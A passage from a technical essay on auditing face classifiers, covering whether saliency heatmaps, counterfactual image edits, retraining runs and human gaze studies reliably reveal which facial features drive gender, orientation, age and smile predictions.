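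The researchers cropped out hair because they found the available methods for editing it unconvincing. Hair length seemed to matter in their error table, where IBM's classifier correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, compared with 99.5% and 90% of lighter-skinned women. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women with hair of the same length.

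Muthukumar and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient part of each image, which for women picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks. They suggest that differences in the structure of these features between ethnic groups cause the unequal errors, but they also describe lip and eye make-up as strong predictors of "female". The search can't separate these two ideas because it shows which regions mattered, not which property of them. Recolouring the lips without changing their outline would have tested make-up separately from structure, much as the brightness edit tested skin tone separately from facial structure.

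### Face structure or presentation?

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a classifier that predicts sexual orientation. Wang and Kosinski published the original study in 2018. They used 35,326 photographs from a US dating website and inferred each person's orientation from the gender of the partners they were seeking. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, their classifier distinguished them correctly 81% of the time, and for women the figure was 71%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, where guessing would give 50%.

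The dispute is about what the classifier detected. The study's abstract mentions both fixed features, such as nose shape, and transient ones, such as grooming. To isolate structure, Wang and Kosinski trained further classifiers on only the positions of points along the face's outline and features. A classifier using the outline alone scored 75% for men and 63% for women. They argued that grooming can hardly change the outline, and took the result as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial structure.

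Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that Wang and Kosinski's own averaged faces showed differences in presentation. The average straight woman appeared to wear eyeshadow, while the average lesbian did not. Glasses were visible on the average gay faces but not on the straight ones, and the average straight man had more facial hair. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then surveyed 8,000 Americans and found matching differences in habits. For women, answers to eight yes-or-no questions about such habits and lifestyle predicted orientation with a score of 0.70 on the same scale, nearly as well as the classifier did from one photograph.

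They also answered the argument about the outline by pointing to camera height. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and one held high does the opposite. If gay and straight people tend to hold the camera at different heights, the measured outline will differ between the groups even if their faces have the same structure.

A region map could not have shown which of the two sides was right. A bright jaw would fit bone structure, a beard or a low camera angle, and bright eyes would fit eye shape, eyeshadow or glasses.

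### What a replication settled

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from three other dating sites. The study also added a classifier that received each face as a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares, too coarse to show the shape of a nose or a mouth. The table gives the probability that each classifier correctly ranks one gay and one straight person, chosen at random, from one photograph of each.

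| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The cropped face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial points only | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| A 5 by 5 grid of colours | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The colour grid worked as well as the facial points, so a classifier doesn't need facial structure to make such predictions, although this doesn't show that Wang and Kosinski's classifier used colour. In Leuner's photographs, all the straight people came from one site, while over 90% of the downloaded photographs of gay people came from two others. If the sites processed images differently or had users in different countries, a classifier could use the resulting colour differences as a shortcut.

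The two studies ranked facial regions differently. In Wang and Kosinski's, the outline of the face predicted sexual orientation at least as well as any other part. In Leuner's, the eyes did best and the outline was among the worst. If the outline reflected a biological difference that held everywhere, it should have done better in Leuner's study, though that sample was also younger and more international.

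Leuner also tested presentation directly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed themselves in two styles, changing their glasses, facial hair or make-up and the height of the camera. Leuner ran these six photographs through all three classifiers, and each classifier gave both photographs of a person the same label. Three people are far too few to support Leuner's conclusion that the models are invariant to such changes. The comparison also used only labels, and a score could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the label.

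In a more informative check, Leuner selected photographs so that equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair, then retrained the classifier. Its score stayed at about 0.67. Balancing glasses gave the same result, so the classifier did not need either cue for men. Too few straight women wore glasses to repeat the test for women, and Leuner didn't balance make-up.

Camera angle correlated only weakly with orientation, at most 0.16. But Leuner had already removed photographs taken from more than 10 degrees above or below, which limits how much angle could matter in this dataset.

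In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang list Leuner's work as a successful replication. Leuner did replicate the finding that a classifier can predict the label from dating photographs, but leaves open how much of that comes from facial structure and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle. Photographing many people in both styles and from several heights would address the question much better than more photographs from dating sites. Even a clear effect of facial structure would not establish that prenatal hormones caused it.

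### Faces that differ in one property

Recruiting hundreds of people to change their hair and make-up is expensive, so researchers have used image generators instead. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used one in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) to test skin tone and hair length, the two properties that Muthukumar and colleagues had studied.

Their generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers into a face, but no single number controls hair length. The researchers generated 5,000 faces, paid people to rate each one on attributes such as hair length, age and skin tone, and calculated which direction of change in the numbers best predicted each rating.

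At first, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine, because the direction for hair length overlapped with the direction for gender. In a simplified two-dimensional example, the direction for longer hair might be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for a more feminine face (0, 1). A step towards longer hair then also moves the face 0.6 towards feminine. Removing the overlap leaves (0.8, 0), which lengthens the hair without moving the face along the gender direction. The researchers applied this correction across all the attributes they had measured.

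They then produced 1,000 sets of eight matching faces, with every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators rated all 8,000 images, and the researchers labelled each image using those ratings rather than the generator's settings. After removing faces that looked fake, ambiguous or under-age, they had 5,335 left.

They tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace. On photographs of real politicians, both made the most errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems in *Gender Shades* had. On the generated faces, skin tone made no consistent difference among faces with the same hair length and gender. Error rates were higher for women with shorter hair than for women with longer hair. In a statistical model that included all the rated attributes, facial hair, make-up, hair length,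 age and gender had significant effects on errors, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the politicians' hair length. Few of the lighter-skinned women in that collection had short hair, so a bias against short hair looked like a bias against dark skin.

Balakrishnan and colleagues' result on skin tone agrees with that of Muthukumar and colleagues, but the two studies seem to disagree on hair. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair was unimportant, but they tested classifiers on images that showed no hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues included hair in their images and found that it affected the classifiers' errors. Both findings can be true, but the second is more relevant to a classifier that receives images of whole heads.

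*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. A generated face has no true identity, so annotators also had to judge whether each pair looked like the same person. Checking generated faces properly can take a lot of work, and this project needed 555,000 human judgements for 48,000 pairs of images.

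### How large is the effect?

A change in error rate can miss a property that moves the scores without changing many labels. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined a measure that uses the scores directly. If $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $C$ is 1 when a property such as blonde hair is present and 0 when it is absent, the effect is

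$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over images, and $do$ means setting the property while leaving everything else unchanged. Without the $do$, the formula would compare blonde people with people who aren't blonde. These groups also differ in gender and make-up, so their average scores would differ even if the classifier ignored hair colour.

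To test how much the two quantities can differ, Goyal and colleagues trained gender classifiers on subsets of CelebA in which the link between blonde hair and gender varied in strength. They then changed the hair colour in test photographs with StarGAN, an existing image editor, and with an editor of their own.

| Blonde women in training data | Blonde men in training data | Difference between blonde and other people | Effect of editing, StarGAN | Effect of editing, own editor |
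|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.152 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.376 | 0.176 | 0.174 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.642 | 0.468 | 0.474 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.752 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

In the first row, comparing the two groups would make hair colour look three times as important as it was. Across the rows, the classifiers relied more on hair colour when it was a better guide to gender. But a network doesn't always rely on a colour that helps predict the answer. In a simpler experiment with pictures of horizontal and vertical bars, colour matched the direction of the bar 90% of the time, and the network still learned to ignore colour.

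The close agreement between the two editors is reassuring, but both could make the same mistakes, and nobody knows the true effect of hair colour on these classifiers. The researchers knew the true effect in the bar pictures because they could redraw the bars. Their method for editing existing photographs gave 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58, and 0.04 when it was 0.39. An alternative that generates both pictures from scratch came much closer, at 0.59 and 0.44, so an edit that seems to have little effect may just be a poor edit.

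The same calculation works for one face. A classifier trained mostly on women with glasses and men without them gave a photograph of someone in glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman. After the editor removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. For a face given to a classifier with a weaker link between glasses and gender, removing the glasses lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92. A heatmap could be bright at the eyes in both cases.

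### Properties outside the expected region

Counterfactual images can also reveal effects that a region map would give no reason to look for. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, studied a classifier that predicts whether a face is smiling. They trained an image generator on CelebA and used it to produce new faces, changing one attribute at a time, such as youth, make-up or stubble. As they moved in small steps from removing an attribute to adding more of it, the classifier's average score changed roughly in proportion.

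In the examples shown, the mouth looks nearly identical before and after the edit, but the classifier's output flips between "smiling" and "not smiling". An auditor who saw a heatmap that was bright on the mouth would probably have been satisfied, since the mouth is where a smile should be. The heatmap would not show that make-up elsewhere on the face could change the output.

The classifier's errors on real photographs fit the finding for make-up. It wrongly reported a smile on 19% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12% of those without it. It missed 4% of smiles on faces with heavy make-up and 10% on faces without it. The faces with and without heavy make-up belong to different people, so these figures can't establish the cause, but they show that the pattern isn't limited to generated faces.

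*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) applied similar edits to a classifier trained on CelebA to predict attractiveness. Of the attributes tested, pale skin raised the score most and baldness lowered it most. Simpler image transformations had shown no noticeable effect of skin colour. So skin tone can matter a lot for one label and hardly at all for another, and a finding about a gender classifier doesn't apply to classifiers trained for other tasks.

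### When an edit changes too much

The main weakness of all these experiments is that the edit may change more than the researcher intended. When Denton and colleagues added make-up, the hair often changed style or colour too, and sometimes a beard appeared or disappeared, so they can't be certain whether the smiling classifier responded to the make-up or to the hair.

This happens because an editor also learns from photographs. In CelebA, people with heavy make-up tend to have long hair and no beard, so a generator trained on CelebA tends to change these features together. The correlations that might lead a classifier to use a shortcut can therefore also spoil the test for it. Training the editor on a different, more varied set of faces helps, but StyleGAN2 learned from a separate collection and still produced unwanted changes.

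In Balakrishnan and colleagues' study, these changes may have hidden an effect of hair length. Hair length made almost no difference to errors on men, but the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. The beard may have pushed the score towards "male" and cancelled the effect of the longer hair. Annotators had rated facial hair, so the researchers could account for it in their statistical model. But they had no ratings for earrings, and noticed only afterwards that the generator tended to add them when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman. The classifiers may have used the earrings to get those faces right, which would make the classifiers seem more accurate on darker-skinned women than they are.

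Asking people to rate every edited image on many attributes catches some of these problems, but only for attributes that someone thought to include. Goyal and colleagues propose two further checks. The first is to have the editor change the label, for instance by turning a 3 into an 8 for a classifier of handwritten digits, which should change the score a lot. The second is to have it change a made-up property unrelated to the image, which should not affect the score. In their digit experiment, the made-up property had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check strongly suggests that the editor is faulty, but an editor that passes both may still change things it shouldn't.

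An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on eyeliner could test this with three edited versions of each photograph in a set of real people. One would have eyeliner added by hand, one would have marks of the same darkness on the eyebrows, and one would go through the editing software with no change requested. If the score for "female" rises clearly with the eyeliner and stays almost the same in the other two versions, neither extra darkness nor the software is likely to explain the rise. Adding eyeliner to men as well as women would show whether the effect depends on the rest of the face.

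## Do other classifiers, other methods and human viewers point to the same features?

An age estimator's heatmaps describe that one trained network and can't establish which features reveal age or which ones people use to judge it. If they are bright around the eyes, another network may estimate age equally well and have heatmaps that are bright on the neck.

This matters when a paper generalises from one network, or when a developer retrains a classifier and assumes the old audit still applies. It is not a problem for an audit of a single deployed classifier, because the auditor wants to know only about that classifier.

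### Six networks and ten training runs

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) compared the heatmaps of networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. The study used 1,367 AI-generated images of many kinds, not only faces. Twenty-five people had rated the images for quality and, separately, for authenticity, meaning how natural they seemed.

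The researchers froze the weights of six pretrained networks. To each network they attached a regression head, a small trainable part that turns the network's features into a predicted rating. They trained ten heads per network, each with different random starting weights and a different split of the images.

They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking. LIME repeatedly hides random sets of image segments and fits a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the segments left visible. Pixel masking makes occlusion maps with squares of three sizes and averages them.

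The table shows how well each network predicted the ratings and how closely its heatmaps for the same image agreed between training runs. All the figures are correlations.

| Network | Predicted and actual authenticity | Same, with quality held constant | Grad-CAM maps between runs | LIME maps between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels) | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
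| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Different networks agreed much less. For each image, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged a network's ten Grad-CAM maps and correlated that average with the other networks' averages. The correlations were low to moderate, and the two VGG networks differed most from the rest. LIME maps also agreed poorly across networks. With pixel masking, the correlations were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGGs. These correlations are averages over images, and on some images the networks agreed well.

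The LIME result is the most convincing of the three, because LIME gave similar maps for different runs of one network but different maps for different networks. The pixel-masking result is hard to interpret because the maps may be noisy. Masking an image for all 60 trained models takes about two hours, so the researchers never measured whether two runs of the same network would agree.

Some of the disagreement between Grad-CAM maps may come from how the researchers applied the method. VGG's grid has four times as many cells as the other models' grids. DenseNet's maps came from its last convolution, which supplies only 48 of the 2,208 channels that reach the head. That could also explain why DenseNet's maps varied most between runs.

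The VGG networks had some of the most stable Grad-CAM maps, but they were tracking quality rather than authenticity. People's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity by recognising quality. With quality held constant, the VGG predictions had almost no relation to authenticity. Their heatmaps consistently marked whatever the networks used to judge quality. The researchers could not have learned this from the maps, and found it only because they had separate quality ratings.

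The agreement of 0.99 between runs is also less impressive than it looks. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of feature maps, and all ten runs used the same feature maps because Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the networks. They did so because about 950 training images were too few to retrain them, and they acknowledge that they measured the stability of the head and not of the whole network.

### The same design trained from scratch

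Heatmaps can vary far more when the whole network is retrained each time. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, trained five ResNet-18 networks to tell young faces from older ones. In 99% of the training images, the person was a young woman or an older man, so a network could do well by recognising gender. The researchers wanted networks that took this shortcut, so they used a training objective that favours easy images and stopped training after 1,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for their final classifiers.

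The five networks had the same design but different random starting weights. For each one, Lee and colleagues marked the heatmap pixels above half the maximum brightness and calculated how much of each facial part those pixels covered.

| Network | Lips | Nose | Eyes | Eyebrows | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 72% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 64% | 50% | 39% | 12% |
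| 4 | 47% | 51% | 38% | 28% | 26% |
| 5 | 18% | 37% | 60% | 74% | 37% |

An auditor would report a focus on the lips after seeing only network 1, but on the eyebrows and eyes after seeing only network 5. Lee and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on different signs of gender, such as lip make-up or hairstyle. The percentages are evidence only that the heatmaps highlight different parts of the image. They also depend on the size of each part, since one bright cell can cover the lips but not a head of hair.

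There is some evidence that the networks' outputs also differed. The researchers used the networks' confidence to pick out images that fit the pattern of young women and older men. A single network kept 84.5% of the images that did fit, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points across five trials, while a majority vote of five networks kept 92.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. So individual networks were unsure about different images, though this doesn't show that the lips or eyebrows were the reason. Covering the lips in the same photographs for all five networks would test that.

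Longer training might make the heatmaps more alike, so these five networks probably don't show how much finished classifiers vary. Still, their differences are enough to make one training run a poor basis for a claim about a type of classifier. Comparing heatmaps before and after fine-tuning also requires knowing how much heatmaps differ between ordinary training runs.

### Do important regions carry over?

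If several face networks rely on the same region, covering it should make all of them fail. In *Faces in Focus* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues tested this on seven face recognition networks. Their main dataset had 1,680 people with at least two photographs each. For each person, they averaged the heatmaps over pairs of photographs, took the brightest 1% of pixels and covered those pixels in every photograph of that person. A region that mattered in only one picture would therefore have little effect.

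With nothing covered, the networks recognised about 97% of matching faces. Covering the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM++ lowered the average to 62%, and covering those chosen by Grad-CAM lowered it to 85%. The drop for Grad-CAM came mostly from a few networks. In one test, covering its pixels cut the accuracy of two FaceNet models to below 80% and left three others almost unchanged. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 96% when the pixels were chosen by LayerCAM or by two methods based on covering random parts of the face.

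Some of the same researchers had earlier found that similarity scores fell when they blacked out the pixels LayerCAM highlighted most strongly, but in the new test the networks still recognised nearly everyone.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also used masks from one network to test the others, on photographs with large differences in pose. Grad-CAM++ masks from one of the FaceNet models lowered the accuracy of all seven networks to between 4% and 15%. Masks from two networks trained on synthetic faces left accuracies between 76% and 94%. But those two networks did as badly as the others when the masks came from networks trained on real faces. The researchers conclude that the important regions transfer well between models. If so, a network can depend on a region that its own heatmap misses but another network's heatmap highlights.

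For one network, however, covering 1% of the pixels with a Grad-CAM++ mask lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 54.9%, while covering 5% lowered it only slightly further, to 54.0%. The drop in accuracy also depended strongly on which network had produced the mask and much less on which network was being tested. Both patterns would appear if some people's masks had hidden nearly the whole photograph. A blank heatmap could cause this, because if every pixel has the value zero, software that selects all pixels at or above the cutoff will include the entire image in the mask. Without a count of the pixels covered for each person, the benchmark is weak evidence that face networks share important regions.

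The choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice of method. Grad-CAM++ lowered average accuracy to 64% when applied to the second-to-last convolutional layer, but only to 83% when applied to the last.

### When methods disagree about one network

Two methods can give different heatmaps for the same network and photograph. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, not including Grad-CAM. Its image tests used a ResNet-18 and 1,449 everyday photographs. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both score individual pixels, produced essentially unrelated rankings (rank correlation 0.001). LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score image segments by hiding some of them, had a correlation of 0.90.

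Two methods that disagree in this way can both be right. Suppose a classifier's score is $3a + b$, where $a$ is the brightness of a dark eyelash pixel, 0.1, and $b$ is the brightness of a light cheek pixel, 0.9. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the photograph, which gives 3 for the eyelash and 1 for the cheek. Integrated Gradients measures how much each pixel adds to the score as the image changes from a reference picture, often plain black, to the photograph. With a black reference, it gives 0.3 for the eyelash and 0.9 for the cheek. The eyelash pixel affects the score more if both pixels change by the same small amount, but blacking out the cheek pixel lowers the score more than blacking out the eyelash pixel.

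Agreement between methods can be just as hard to interpret as disagreement. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide segments of the image, and the unnatural-looking results could mislead both methods in the same way. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM always match at the last layer of a standard ResNet, so running both there adds no evidence. Developers can also control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a network (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023). A network trained for agreement may be easier to explain, but the agreement alone doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful.

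Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate study, participants compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts criminal risk scores. About a third of their reasons for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had seen disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

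When methods disagree about which features matter, an auditor can use the disagreement to decide what to test. Choosing between the methods by intuition is especially risky with faces, because nearly everyone expects the eyes and mouth to matter. The auditor can compare facial regions rather than pixels, for example by listing each method's five highest-scoring regions. If Grad-CAM ranks the mouth first and LIME ranks the hair first, the auditor can test the classifier with each region covered, since it may rely on either or both. An auditor who can retrain the classifier can repeat the tests on several versions to see whether the finding holds beyond one training run.

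### Comparing heatmaps with human gaze

In *The differences in essential facial areas for impressions*, Sano, Shi and Kawabata (2024) asked whether networks and people use the same parts of a face to judge attractiveness, dominance, and masculinity or femininity. They tracked the eyes of 35 participants, who looked at each face for five seconds and then rated it. The participants looked mainly at the eyes, nose and mouth.

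The researchers then trained small networks to predict the ratings and averaged their Grad-CAM maps. These maps covered wider areas, including the eyebrows, the brow ridges and the chin. The brightness of each area in the heatmaps did not correlate significantly with how long people looked at it.

The networks are a weak point of this comparison. On faces they were not trained on, their predictions had average correlations of only 0.43 to 0.68 with the ratings. Sano and colleagues made the heatmaps with versions trained on all 200 faces of each sex, which predicted the ratings of those same faces with correlations of 0.97 or more. Those versions had probably memorised details of individual photographs, so their heatmaps may be weak evidence of what generally makes a face look dominant or attractive.

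Sano and colleagues also measured the distance between gaze and heatmaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical maps. They got values between 9.85 and 22.54, and note that good models of human gaze score below 1. But this measure is very sensitive to areas where a heatmap is zero, and Grad-CAM's ReLU step can produce many such areas. For example, a face might be divided into two cells that people look at equally, with a heatmap that is bright only on the first. The divergence from gaze to heatmap is then infinite unless the software replaces the zero with a tiny number. For the same two maps, it is about 7.4 if that number is $10^{-7}$ and 17.7 if it is $10^{-16}$. The large values do indicate a mismatch, but they are a poor measure of how big it is.

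Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, tracked the gaze of 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians. The participants viewed 16 photographs of children and teenagers, ten of whom had a genetic condition such as Down syndrome, and said whether each person had one. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise the conditions and made occlusion heatmaps for the correct label.

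Overlap is the area that both maps marked divided by the area that at least one of them marked. The gaze maps of clinicians who answered correctly had an average overlap of 0.15 with the classifier's heatmaps. Their overlap with the gaze maps of non-clinicians who answered correctly was 0.47. The gaze maps and heatmaps each covered about 7% of the face, so an overlap of 0.15 means they shared roughly a quarter of their marked areas. Two areas of that size placed at random would overlap by about 0.04, so the classifier and the clinicians agreed more than chance would predict.

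The way the gaze maps were processed may have lowered their overlap with the classifier's heatmaps. The researchers subtracted each group's average gaze pattern from its gaze maps to remove the usual attention to the eyes, nose and mouth. They describe no such step for the heatmaps. If the classifier relied on the eyes for most conditions, its heatmaps would still show the eyes, while the gaze maps would show them less.

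### Why gaze can't test a heatmap

A heatmap can differ from human gaze and still be faithful, because the classifier may rely on features that people don't look at. In that case, a heatmap that matched gaze would be misleading. Duong and colleagues' occlusion maps overlapped little with gaze, even though they reflect actual effects on the classifier's output.

A match with human gaze doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful either. People look at the eyes, nose and mouth of almost any face, and Grad-CAM tends to mark the centre of aligned faces for very different tasks. A fixed blob over the nose, drawn without running a network, might also match gaze fairly well, though randomisation checks would expose it.

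Gaze also may not show which features people rely on. Duong and colleagues note that an expert may recognise the decisive feature immediately and then spend most of the time searching for subtler ones. Someone can also notice thick eyebrows while looking at the eyes. Sano and colleagues note that visually striking areas attract the eye whether or not they influence the judgement.

Comparing a network's judgement with people's would be more informative if both saw the same edited faces. Sano and colleagues altered the shape of each face in steps, and participants' ratings changed along with the shape, but those edits changed the whole face at once. If they had edited only the eyebrows, they could have compared the change in people's ratings with the change in the network's predictions, and tested directly whether both relied on the eyebrows.

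## If the heatmap moves after fine-tuning, has the classifier's reasoning changed?

Not necessarily. A heatmap can move because the network has learned new features, because it gives its old features different weights, or largely because of how the software scales the picture. Researchers who fine-tune a classifier to remove a bias often print a heatmap from before next to one from after, and treat the attention shift between them as a change in how the classifier decides. Jaiswal and colleagues did this after fine-tuning DeepFace on a few dozen photographs. An attention shift is only a change in where the heatmap is bright between two versions of a model. (The term has nothing to do with the attention layers of transformers.)

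### Doctors and nurses

The practice goes back to the original Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The classifier did well on other images from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. Its heatmaps were bright on faces and hairstyles, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

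The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new classifier reached 90% accuracy. The paper's appendix compares the two networks on three photographs. Both networks correctly labelled the first as a nurse, but the old network's map was bright on the face and the new network's on the short sleeves. In each of the other two, the old network mislabelled a doctor as a nurse, and its map marked the face and hair. The new network labelled both correctly, and its maps marked the white coat and the stethoscope.

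The paper doesn't make clear whether its two accuracy figures come from the same test images. It reports 82% "at test time" and 90% on "a more balanced test set". This matters because a rule that used only gender, calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse, would be right on 85.5% of images with the original proportions but on only 50% of a balanced set. If the 82% comes from a skewed set, the first network was tested on an easier set, and the eight-point gain understates the improvement. If both figures come from the same balanced set, the improvement is eight points, and the first network must have used more than gender to reach 82%. Either way, the accuracy figures support the claim that rebalancing made the classifier rely less on gender, unless the test sets differed in some other way.

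The heatmaps don't show that the classifier now relies on coats and stethoscopes. The only evidence is the maps of three photographs, and because VGG-16 flattens its last feature maps, Grad-CAM can highlight cells that added nothing to the classifier's score. Erasing the stethoscope from the photographs and running both networks again would have tested the claim. Tong and Kagal's later version of the experiment is a reason for caution, since balancing the training images changed their classifier's answers much more than its heatmaps.

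### Three sources of an attention shift

The toy gender classifier has an eye channel with a weight of 2 and a mouth channel with a weight of 1. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the eye weight to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The left mouth cell still contributes 0.75 to the score, but it is now the brightest cell, replacing the left eye, which was at 2. After division by the maximum, the mouth cell's displayed value rises from 0.375 to 1, and on a blue-to-red palette it turns from light blue to red. An auditor would probably report that the classifier had learned to rely on the mouth, when fine-tuning had only reduced its use of the eyes.

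Exactly the same heatmap also results from a very different change, in which the weights stay the same but the mouth channel responds four times as strongly to the photograph.

| | Left eye | Right eye | Left mouth | Right mouth | Score | Displayed values, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 |
| Eye weight cut to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.67, 0.33, 1, 0.33 |
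| Mouth channel four times stronger | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.67, 0.33, 1, 0.33 |

If covering a region removes exactly what that region contributed to the score, covering the mouth lowers the score by 1 in the second row and by 4 in the third. The scaled heatmaps are the same in both cases, but the unscaled ones differ.

Even in the second row, the mouth has become more important in one sense, because it now supplies 1 of 1.75 points instead of 1 of 4. If the classifier labeled a face "female" only for scores above 1, covering the mouth would now change the label, but it would not have before. So a region can become more decisive even though the network processes it exactly as it used to.

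An auditor who has both versions of a network can separate new weights from new features. Let $\alpha_k$ and $A^k$ be the Grad-CAM weight and feature map of channel $k$ before fine-tuning, and let primes mark the values afterwards. Before ReLU and scaling, the change in the map is

$$L' - L = \sum_k (\alpha'_k - \alpha_k)\,A^k + \sum_k \alpha'_k\,(A'^k - A^k)$$

The first sum is the part due to reweighting the old features, and the second is the part due to changes in the features. In the second row of the table, the first sum is −1.5 at the left eye and −0.75 at the right eye, and the second sum is zero. In the third row, the first sum is zero and the second is 2.25 and 0.75 at the mouth. The split is less informative after long fine-tuning because a channel that used to detect earrings may now detect eyelashes.

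Features can also change without moving the map, for instance if fine-tuning turned an eyeliner detector into an eye-shape detector. An unchanged map therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning is unchanged. Conversely, fine-tuning a classifier with several outputs could add the same image-dependent quantity to every class score. By Lerma and Lucas's argument, this can move the maps without changing any probability.

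### Retraining part of the network

Researchers can rule out changed features by freezing them, as Park and He did when they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18. Any shift in such a network's heatmap comes from new weights on existing channels.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained networks on data with shortcuts, including CelebA photographs in which hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut. They then retrained only the last layer, which reweights the features a network has already learned, on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer helped. Reweighting alone worked about as well as more elaborate methods that change how the whole network is trained. The networks had evidently learned the intended features alongside the shortcut, but the last layer had made too little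 use of them.

The same may be true of the doctor and nurse classifier. ImageNet's categories include "lab coat" and "stethoscope", so VGG-16 had learned to recognise these objects before it was fine-tuned on the search results. Rebalancing may have added no new features for recognising doctors and only given the existing stethoscope features more weight than hair. Retraining only the last layer on the balanced images would have shown whether reweighting existing features was enough.

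Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*. They had vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, read words hidden in pictures, such as a beach scene in which the people and objects together spell a word. After the researchers fine-tuned the part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that processes images, the model could read 89% of the words in one type of picture, up from 0.5%. Its Grad-CAM maps became brighter and more widespread in the early layers and weaker in the later ones, which suggested that the early layers were responsible for the improvement.

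The researchers checked this by fine-tuning the early, middle and late layers separately. Fine-tuning only the early layers improved the classifier nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and far more than fine-tuning only the middle or late layers. This check doesn't depend on the heatmaps, so it does support the idea that the early layters matter. It shows that changing them is enough to get nearly all of the improvement, but not that full fine-tuning works in the same way, or that the wider bright areas in the heatmaps are related to the improvement.

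### Neckties and smiles

The most systematic before-and-after study of faces uses saliency methods other than Grad-CAM. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) selected CelebA photographs so that wearing a necktie was correlated with whether the person smiled. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect smiles in these photographs, applied five methods for removing the bias, and tested the resulting models on photographs without the correlation.

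The study's main saliency method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs so that the total stays constant. It keeps evidence against a label, which Grad-CAM discards. In the averaged maps of people in ties, the tie area supported the correct answer when they were unsmiling and counted strongly against it when they were smiling. This suggests that the network treated a tie as a sign that someone was not smiling. A Grad-CAM map for "smiling" could have left the tie dark in the smiling group.

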